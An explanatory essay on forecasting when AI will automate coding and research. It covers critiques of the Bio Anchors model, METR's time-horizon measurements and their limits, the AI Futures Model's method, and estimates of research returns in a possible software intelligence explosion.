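Hobbhahn's best guess is that algorithms improve at about half the rate researchers later measured for language models. He still gets a date of 2036, partly because he makes the model 1.5 orders of magnitude smaller relative to the brain. Different corrections can thus lead to similar dates, so the agreement between Crox's corrected model and what people in the field now expect doesn't show that he corrected the right things.

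Hobbhahn said that he had listed his disagreements before seeing what dates they implied, and would have argued for later dates if that had been the result. This is a good procedure, but for his personal view he worked backwards from the result. He adjusted the weights of the anchors to allow for wars, pandemics and other things outside the model, and told readers to ignore the weights and look only at the final distribution. By December 2023 his median was 2030 or earlier.

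Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project now publishes its own forecasts, recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet around the time it came out, replacing each number with one he thought more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people should admit that their intuition comes before the numbers. Kokotajlo thought the model had changed his intuitions, though he wasn't sure. He agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions and that intuitions still play a central role in his own models.

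His experience fits both readings. Someone who knew better numbers in 2020 would have got a better date, and so would someone who expected AGI by 2030 and adjusted the spreadsheet until it gave a matching date.

Another commenter suspected that social pressure had partly determined Cotra's answer in advance, and that if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have changed other numbers to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had little room to do this, since only one study had measured algorithmic progress in modern AI, and even its unadjusted rate would have given a date that was much too late. The commenter pointed to her 2022 revision, which reached 2040 in several ways without changing that rate. The model therefore had room for an earlier date in 2020, but we can't tell from the numbers whether social pressure kept her from using it.

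Hobbhahn wanted to replace Cotra's fixed values for falling compute prices and algorithmic progress with distributions, which would have helped with all of these problems. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that moderate uncertainty about each value would make the final distribution much wider, and that Bio Anchors may then do little to narrow anyone's uncertainty. The comment acknowledges that Cotra made modest claims and tested other settings.

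Crox's update has the same weakness. The measured 95% interval for algorithmic progress runs from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year. If physical compute grows fourfold a year, covering 5.3 orders of magnitude takes between 3.8 and 6.2 years, which puts the date between late 2028 and early 2031. If the requirement stays at 10^36, the date falls between mid-2031 and mid-2035. Alexander agrees with Hobbhahn that Cotra might have seen how much depended on the rate of algorithmic progress if she had used distributions. Distributions would also have put more than her 10% probability on dates as early as people now expect.

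Nostalgebraist made a narrower version of the objection, arguing that Cotra's model mostly amounts to assuming that Moore's law will continue, because any requirement eventually becomes affordable if computation keeps getting cheaper. That was a fair description of the slow forecast. In the medium-horizon case, cheaper computation supplies about 3.2 OOMs between 2020 and 2046. In Crox's version it supplies only 0.6 to 1 of the 5.3 OOMs, and most of the rest comes from larger budgets and better algorithms. Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that a complicated model can depend on one or two guesses. Nostalgebraist had also named algorithmic progress as one of those guesses.

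### A problem that faster algorithms make worse

Cotra judged how far the algorithms of 2020 were behind the brain partly by comparing machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whose comment Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422*, pointed out that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have produced almost the same estimate twenty years earlier or later.

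This undermines the estimate's base year. If the comparison gives 10^35 FLOP whenever someone makes it, that number isn't tied to 2020 algorithms. The mistake would be tolerable at Cotra's slow rate of progress, because the compute needed halves every three years and so falls by only 2 OOMs in twenty years. At threefold a year, it falls by 9.5 OOMs. Correcting the rate therefore makes the requirement less trustworthy, which counts against the claim that only one number was wrong. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this.

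It affects some parts of Bio Anchors more than others. The neural-network anchors also use measurements of how much data models need, which depend on the methods of the time. But the model size in those anchors is still based on the comparison with the brain.

### How to tell the two readings apart

If AGI arrives around 2030, both sides will count it as evidence for their view. Alexander will say the corrected model was right, and Yudkowsky will point out that he expected early dates without the model. A better test has to use the model's predictions about the years before then.

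One way to tell whether the requirement is low or still 10^36 is to track how quickly AI takes over research tasks. Researchers would need to measure the same set of tasks every few months, with the same definition of automation. On Crox's reading, with a low requirement and a gap of 6 orders of magnitude, AI's share of the tasks doubles about every five months at current growth, from 2.5% at the end of 2024 to 20% in spring 2026. If the requirement is still 10^36 and the gap is 10 orders of magnitude, the share doubles about every nine months and reaches 20% in early 2027. Anthropic's figures for work that Claude leads rose at least 26-fold in six months, far faster than in either case, so they probably reflect a threshold that the models happened to cross.

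The commenter who defended compute-based forecasts on Yudkowsky's post proposed ways to test the comparison between nature and machines. Researchers could choose the measures in advance, add more examples, and repeat the comparison for the machines of 1950 and 2000. If the gap between natural and artificial designs is constant across fields but shrinks over time, the comparison gives information about a particular year. If the gap is the same in every period, Schneider-Joseph is right that the base year is arbitrary.

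Some defenders make a weaker claim for the method. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* treats it as a tool for informing timelines, and *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* makes a similar case. An upper bound near 2050 would be correct if AGI arrived in 2030, but also if it arrived on any other early date, so it is easy to be right in this sense.

A bound can still fail if a company trains a model with enough compute and does not get transformative AI (TAI). If compute grows 12-fold a year, the largest runs would pass the short-horizon median of 10^31 FLOP (in 2020 terms) in late 2027 and the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 around the start of 2031. If the method is sound, forecasters should move weight to the higher anchors each time runs pass a median without producing TAI, and their dates should become later. Yudkowsky's objection would be stronger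 if they instead found new reasons to keep the date a few years away.

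## Why do newer models forecast from the length of tasks AI can do?

Every forecast date so far depends on a training requirement that nobody can observe until somebody builds the AI. By 2025, AI could do enough useful work that forecasters could instead measure the length of tasks it can complete, see how fast that length was growing, and extend the trend to tasks long enough to matter.

The most detailed forecast of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others. It argues that measured performance is now better evidence about the compute AGI needs than any comparison with the brain. It takes its measurements from METR, whose tests Crox had also used.

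### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Length means how long a skilled person takes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours. It usually finishes several times faster than a person. (This is a different quantity from the effective horizon length in Bio Anchors.)

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four files, take a person a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data into another format, working out the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A computer scores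 every task.

To find the lengths, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the probability of success is one half.

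The same curve gives the 80% time horizon, which was 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizon in the first measurements. If it is five times shorter, the odds of success quadruple each time the task length is divided by five. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours would then complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 94% of 12-minute tasks.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one of them may be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the results, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

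### What the measurements show, and where they stop

In the original data, the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240) since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks, on which the horizon had grown faster, doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

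| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

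Part of the speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89. The new set lowered METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. (METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its current values differ a little from the January ones in the table.)

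Even so, growth since 2025 has clearly been faster than the old trend. In the new set, o3 had a horizon of two hours when it came out in April 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought the best models to about seven hours by May 2026, and doubling every four months to about 19 hours.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it had almost no tasks that long. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by the news site The Decoder. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and estimated how long the others take. When a model passes nearly every task in the set, the task length at which its estimated success rate falls to 50% lies beyond the data, and a few results on the longest tasks can change that estimate greatly.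 METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the set nearly saturated.

Adding longer tasks is expensive because someone has to write them and then pay professionals to spend days or weeks on each. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would give up by 2027, and that nobody could then tell steady growth from growth about to take off. METR has continued so far, and in November 2026 it published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they add in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

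### From 16 hours to a year

If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, a trend that stood at 16 hours in May 2026 reaches a one-year task in September 2028. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, which is 125 times 16 hours. That is about seven doublings, since 2^7 is 128, and seven doublings take 28 months.

The table repeats this calculation for other doubling times and required horizons. The 80% row assumes that the horizon at 80% success is still five times shorter, or a little over three hours.

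| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Months, doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month (167 hours), 50% success | 3.4 | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| One year, 50% success | 7 | 21 | 28 | 49 |
| Three years, 50% success | 8.6 | 26 | 34 | 60 |
| One year, 80% success | 9.3 | 28 | 37 | 65 |

The doubling time affects the forecast more than the starting point does. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview's horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Starting from the top of that interval brings the one-year task forward by only seven months, and starting from the bottom delays it by less than four. Lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven, the average since 2019, moves the date from September 2028 to June 2030. Kwa and colleagues made the same point about their own forecast of when AI would manage one-month tasks. Halving the starting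 horizon would have delayed that date by 0.6 years, and doubling the doubling time would have delayed it by 4.8 years.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends METR's trend in the same way to tasks that take a workday, a workweek, a workmonth and a workyear. It leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours and describes the resulting dates as extrapolations, not as forecasts of when AI will replace software products.

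The calculation leaves out three things that could speed up or slow down the trend. Companies may not be able to keep increasing their compute and staff as quickly as they have. AI may speed up the research that makes AI better. Each step up in task length may also be easier or harder to achieve than the one before. The AI Futures Model is meant to include all three.

### How the AI Futures Model turns horizons into a date

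Like Bio Anchors, the model forecasts when effective compute will reach the amount needed for a milestone, but it estimates that amount differently. Its milestone is the automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers. More exactly, an automated coder sent back to the present would get as much coding done on its own as the human coders do without AI.

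The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the METR horizon that an automated coder would need.
2. Estimate how much effective compute the next doubling of the horizon will take, using the current doubling time.
3. Add up the effective compute for all the doublings between the current horizon and the required one. This gives the requirement.
4. Simulate compute, staff and AI's help with research to find when effective compute gets there.

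The required horizon in the first step is a judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his median estimate of it from three years to one, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, this moves the forecast a little over six months earlier. The change makes sense if Opus 4.6 was more useful than its measured horizon suggested. If it was only as useful as that horizon suggested, Kokotajlo counted the same progress twice, because his trend already included the measurement.

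In the same update, the authors shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland).

For the second step, past AI models show roughly how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon takes. In the AI Futures Model, GPT-5 has about 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-4. The time horizon METR measures rose about 60-fold between them, or about six doublings, so each doubling took roughly 0.7 orders of magnitude.

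These orders of magnitude cover more than the ones in Crox's update. Gaining four of them in the 29 months between the two releases means growth of about 45-fold a year, while Crox measured 12-fold. His figure covers bigger training runs and better algorithms for pre-training. The AI Futures Model counts anything that improves performance, including better data and reinforcement learning, and expresses it as the compute that a fixed training process would have needed for the same result. A training requirement from one model is therefore of little use in the other.

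If every doubling costs the same amount of effective compute, the horizon grows exponentially as long as effective compute does. The authors usually assume that doublings get cheaper. If the next one takes d orders of magnitude and each later one takes b times as much as the one before, then n doublings take:

total = d × (1 − b^n) / (1 − b)

If d is 0.7 and b is 0.9, the 9.3 doublings to a one-year horizon at 80% success take 4.4 orders of magnitude. They would take 6.5 if each doubling took the same amount. With b at 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 7 orders of magnitude.

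### Coding and research judgement

The last step is to simulate how quickly effective compute grows. The authors project its physical part, training compute, separately, so the interest lies in software efficiency. An AI company improves it by running experiments. Its progress depends on how many experiments it runs and on how much it learns from each, so research effort comes to:

research effort = number of experiments × average value of an experiment

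AI can raise both terms. Coding is the part of the work that gets experiments running. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of effective compute:

share = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀/E)^k)

E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half of the tasks, and k sets how quickly AI takes over the rest. A company divides its compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and running its AI coders. Faster coding alone soon stops helping much, because the experiments still need chips.

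The value of an experiment depends on what the authors call research taste, the ability to choose a promising direction, pick the right experiment and learn from the result. They think research taste improves as effective compute grows, and they estimate the rate from how quickly AI has passed through the range of human ability on other measures. They call an AI whose research taste matches the best human researcher's a superhuman AI researcher. At that point, the company no longer needs human researchers.

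This creates a loop in which more effective compute makes AI better at coding and at choosing experiments, which raises software efficiency and so adds effective compute. As in Davidson's model, each further improvement takes more research than the last, so the loop speeds up only if AI improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. The authors' own simulations give different results for how strong the loop is after coding is fully automated.

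| Part | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model | AI Futures Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the requirement | The brain | The brain | METR's time horizons |
| AI's help with research | None | Takes over a growing share of research tasks | Takes over coding tasks and improves research taste |
| Algorithmic progress | Fixed trend | Depends on research, with diminishing returns | Depends on research, with diminishing returns |
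| Chips | Fixed trend | Improve faster as AI helps | Projected separately, without AI's help |
| Wider economy | Sets a ceiling on spending | Grows faster as AI automates work | Left out |

The AI Futures Model is narrower than Davidson's because it leaves out AI that designs chips or builds factories. Lifland shortens his takeoff forecast to allow for this. The model also assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, which he thinks makes its dates slightly too early. Its authors say that only some of the inputs rest on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

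In the table above, a four-month doubling time puts a one-year horizon at 80% success 37 months after May 2026, in June 2029. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028, about a year earlier. The model's additions to the simple trend, easier doublings and AI's help with research, must together account for that gap, after allowing for any slowdown in compute.

### Should the horizon ever become infinite?

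The argument that each doubling of the time horizon should be easier than the last starts from what AGI could do. An AI that matched human experts at everything could complete tasks of any length at least as reliably as they do, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches an infinite horizon, so if AGI arrives on some date, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential. Kwa and colleagues accept this reasoning in their original paper.

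METR's data don't show such a curve, however. METR compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic (becoming infinite on a definite date) fits for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. The theory implies that the curve must bend if AGI is coming, but it doesn't give the date of the bend, which a forecast for the next three years depends on.

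The blogger titotal raised this objection in 2025 against the first model of this kind, which the AI Futures Project had published with its scenario *AI 2027*. That model extended METR's trend to a superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone than the automated coder. Reaching it would be equivalent to replacing each of a company's engineers with 30 copies of its best one, each working 30 times faster. According to titotal, the model's faster-than-exponential curve fitted past horizons poorly and largely determined its forecast in advance.

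If each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, measuring today's horizon more carefully hardly changes the forecast date, but the assumed speedup changes it a great deal. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 40 months in total, whatever the starting horizon. A model with a 16-hour horizon reaches a one-year horizon in 21 months, and a model with a 16-second horizon reaches it in 35. On an exponential curve, where every doubling takes four months, the shorter starting horizon would add 47 months instead of 14.

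The authors kept the curve but conceded other faults. With median inputs, the AI 2027 model gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder on the faster-than-exponential curve and September 2028 on the exponential one. The model of December 2025 gave December 2031. The authors traced the five years between the first and last of these dates to four changes:

- about two years from giving AI a smaller effect on research before the milestone
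- about one year from new estimates, mostly of how horizons grow
- about one year from slower growth in compute and staff
- about one year from counting the compute that experiments need

The largest change corrects a structural mistake in the old model, which assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. This ignored the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, which Davidson had allowed for in 2023. A programming error had also exaggerated how much AI would help before the milestone was reached. Fixing these mistakes moved the date more than any new measurement of AI did.

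None of the four changes settles the shape of the curve. Kokotajlo reported that switching from his preferred curve to an exponential one delayed the forecast arrival of his automated coder by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months, the exponential curve gave 2030. A commenter who tried an exponential curve in the online model got 2042.

Kokotajlo leaned against reading the speed-up since 2024 as the start of the bend, because other benchmarks sped up at the same time, including ones that nobody expects to grow without limit. He thought it more likely that companies had begun to use much more compute for reinforcement learning. They can't keep multiplying that amount once it makes up most of their training compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from 2026, put the growth of horizons at about tenfold a year and predicted that this limit would slow it in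 2026 or 2027.

### Equal steps on the chart may not be equal gains

A doubling from 4 to 8 minutes takes up as much room on METR's chart as one from 4 to 8 hours. METR's formula treats the two as equal increases in difficulty for AI, because it assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by estimating the shape of the line from the data. Their version predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line did.

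Tasks barely get harder as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. A model that can do the 3-minute tasks can therefore do many of the 30-minute ones, and going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models of 2023 and 2024 moved through this range, so some of the rapid growth in that period was probably due to the tasks' similar difficulty rather than to better models.

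This has little effect on the past trend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and their rescaled results almost matched METR's chart. They don't dispute that horizons grew exponentially, but extending the trend is uncertain because there may be other flat or steep stretches among tasks of 100 or 1,000 hours, where nobody has data. If there is a steep one below 2,000 hours, seven doublings will take longer than 28 months.

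Kokotajlo named two further faults in the method. The people who did the longest tasks seem to have been more skilled than those who did the short ones, so the scale may be distorted. And because METR fits a separate slope for each model, a model that improves only on the easiest tasks can receive a shorter horizon, since its curve becomes steeper and can cross 50% at a shorter task length. Using a single slope for all models removes the second fault. METR has tried this, and Nguyen and Fithian used it as their starting point.

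### Is success half the time good enough?

A 50% success rate would be too low for most employers, but METR replies that the choice of threshold barely changes the trend. In the original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. If the 50% horizon stays 4 to 6 times as long as the 80% horizon, a forecaster who requires 80% reliability has to wait for 2 to 2.6 more doublings, or 8 to 10 months at the recent pace.

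The delay could be much longer for work that has to be almost perfect. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple explanation of METR's results, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. The agent's chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by the 50% horizon. If so, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it.

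METR's measured 80% horizon is less than a third of its 50% horizon, and extending its fitted curve to 99% gives a horizon about 200 times shorter than the 50% one. Going from 50% to 99% success on tasks of a given length would take six to eight more doublings, or roughly two to two and a half years at four months each. METR can't measure the 99% horizon directly, because that would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would spoil the result. The AI Futures Model uses the 80% horizon, and the long horizon it requires leaves some more room for unreliability.

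### Test tasks are cleaner than real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and scored by computer, whereas most jobs involve other people, half-stated goals and results that only a person can judge. METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's working day. Such a horizon is closer to what a new employee or outside contractor could do without knowing the project.

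METR measured this difference on fixes to its own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would. In one case, the maintainers needed less than five minutes to write comments in ten files, and the agents failed all 30 attempts.

Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. If that holds for real work too, messiness lowers the horizon by a constant factor, which causes only a short delay. For example, if the horizon were 20 times shorter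 on real work than on the tests, models would reach a given horizon on real work 4.3 doublings later, or 17 months at the recent pace. The AI Futures Model already allows for part of this delay by requiring a horizon of a year or more, even though few coding tasks in a company take that long.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, disputes the horizon's growth rate as well as its level. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI inside their own companies. It reports that the 80%-success horizon on OpenAI's real internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. If he is right, the gap between tests and work is widening, and a fixed allowance won't cover it. Four months is long enough for only one doubling at METR's pace, but his data come from the kind of work that an automated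 coder would have to take over.

METR's newer tests suggest that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Growth still looked exponential on tasks that a computer can check.

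These results matter less for the AI Futures Model's forecast of the automated coder than for its forecast of what follows. Designing a useful evaluation is close to what the AI Futures Model calls research taste. METR's time horizons provide little evidence about that ability, so extending them isn't enough to forecast fully automated research.

### Coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had come to share several of these doubts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they wrote that the horizon method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people who disagree about the shape of the curve get vastly different dates. The update added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute the milestone requires.

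Their preferred measure is coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the growth of uplift minus 1. Going from 1.1 to 1.2 therefore counts as a doubling, although the engineers work only 9% faster. As an invented example, if uplift is 1.5 today and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 10, the extra speed must grow from 0.5 to 9, which takes 4.2 doublings.

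This measures actual work inside AI companies, including the messy parts, and it avoids having to define a one-year task. Forecasters still have to decide which uplift corresponds to the milestone. They also need a reliable record of past uplift, and in December 2025 Kokotajlo had wanted to use this trend but thought the data didn't exist. Engineers had been saying that AI made them faster, but it was unclear by how much. The doubling time is calculated from uplift minus 1, which is very small when uplift is close to 1, so errors in a few early values would change the estimate a lot.

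The other new anchor is revenue. The simplest version, from December 2025, extrapolates the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Revenue is easy to count and shows what customers will pay for. However, sales in every earlier technology industry eventually levelled off, and it is unclear how much revenue would correspond to AGI or to an automated coder. Kokotajlo trusted this method less than the full model but gave it some weight.

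With the new anchors, the authors' dates moved only slightly earlier, and the authors felt somewhat more confident in them. The three anchors are not fully independent checks, because each one sets only the amount of effective compute that an automated coder needs, and the same simulation then estimates when a company will reach that amount. If the simulation overestimates how much AI speeds up research, the dates from all three will be too early.

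## Can AI research keep accelerating without more hardware?

In the AI Futures Model and Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, AI speeds up AI research while companies keep buying chips. Adding chips takes time, but a company can use a better AI model for research as soon as it has one. So in 2025 Davidson asked whether, if AI did all the research and nobody added chips, software progress would keep accelerating or slow down.

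*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for progress that keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Software here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data and the tools around a model.

Full automation would first sharply increase the number of researchers. The chips that train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. They guessed that such a workforce might shorten the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two months. The increase could be much smaller at first. If an AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand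 people.

A jump happens once, however, and progress could slow down again afterwards.

### The condition for acceleration

Eth and Davidson explain the condition with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so that the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling is harder because the easy ideas have gone. If it takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows down. Progress keeps a constant pace if it takes four papers, twice as many as before, because the workforce has also doubled.

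The equation for software in the Full Takeoff Model gives the same result. Efficiency is S = k × R^r, where R is cumulative research input and r is the returns to research. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the input added each year is proportional to S, since doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Dividing that yearly input by the total gives the growth rate of R:

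g(R) = c × S/R = c × k × R^(r − 1)

Here c is a constant, and software grows at r times this rate. If r is above 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles efficiency, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as research accumulates. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls.

(With Davidson's penalty λ for duplicated work, the product of r and λ has to exceed 1. Past data determine only this product, so from here on r includes the penalty.)

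Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers work on it, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days, about the pace Eth and Davidson use as an illustration.

| Returns (r) | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | Total for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
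| 0.7 | 40 days | 98 days | 435 days | 4.4 years |
| 1.0 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 300 days |
| 1.25 | 26 days | 17 days | 9 days | 174 days |

If returns (r) stayed at 1.25, infinitely many doublings would fit into 232 days. This can't happen, so r must fall at some point as software approaches its limits.

Progress can still be fast for a while with returns below 1. With returns of 0.7, efficiency rises 32-fold in the first ten months. Eth and Davidson thought this pace was in the same range as current growth from better software, better chips and bigger budgets combined. It would also occur when AI could already do all of the research.

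### Estimates of the returns

Nobody has measured r for AI that does its own research, so all the estimates come from research by people. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied five kinds of software. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published estimates for language models and image recognition in 2025. Computer vision is also the basis for the figure in Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

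*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate, from October 2026. It uses the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance, which determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. Most of the other estimates use the compute needed to train such a model.

| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
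| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer vision | | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Reinforcement learning | | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Solvers for logic problems | | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Linear programming | | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
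| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only two of the ranges lie entirely above it. One is for language models, the most relevant field, and the other is for programs that solve logic problems, which are much further from modern AI.

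Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho say computer chess has the best data, and the central estimate of returns there is below 1. They warn that simply dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort overestimates the returns in chess, probably by a lot. Eth and Davidson's range and Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 both come from this kind of division. If it has the same bias in AI research, correcting for it could easily bring Tadepalli's estimate below 1.

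Tadepalli's estimate also relies on an average of four very different measurements of algorithmic progress, which range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. He compared that average with the growth in staff at AI companies, which was about 2.4-fold a year. The slowest measurement alone would give returns of 0.1, and the fastest 1.4.

Even if r is above 1, the software improvement needed to accelerate progress depends heavily on its exact value. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculated in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if r is between 1.2 and 1.9, and there are no other obstacles, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation. But the equation above implies that growth is proportional to S^(1 − 1/r), so reaching that pace requires software to become about 130 times as efficient if r is 1.9, and a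 million times as efficient if r is 1.2. Software may not have room for a millionfold improvement.

Davidson and Houlden tried to allow for such limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. To estimate the limits, they asked various people how far efficiency might improve beyond the level of the human brain. In a comment on the paper, one of the two accepted that this estimate was especially speculative and that a much wider range would have been fairer. A wider range would also have raised the estimated probability of the most dramatic outcomes.

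### More researchers for the same chips

The main objection is that AI systems doing research need chips for their experiments as well as to run themselves. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the number of AI researchers rises a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, most of the new researchers will have no chips to test their ideas on.

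How much this matters depends on how well more thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ) in the CES function from Davidson's model. Suppose thinking and experiments have equal weight in research, and the amount of thinking rises a thousandfold while the stock of chips stays fixed.

| σ | Meaning | Research output rises |
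| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Every new idea needs its own experiment | Not at all |
| 0.67 | Thinking replaces experiments poorly | 3.8-fold (at most 4-fold) |
| 2 | Thinking replaces experiments well | 266-fold |

When σ is below 1, research output has a ceiling, however many AI researchers there are. The loop must then eventually slow down at any value of r, unless experiments come to need less compute or become more informative.

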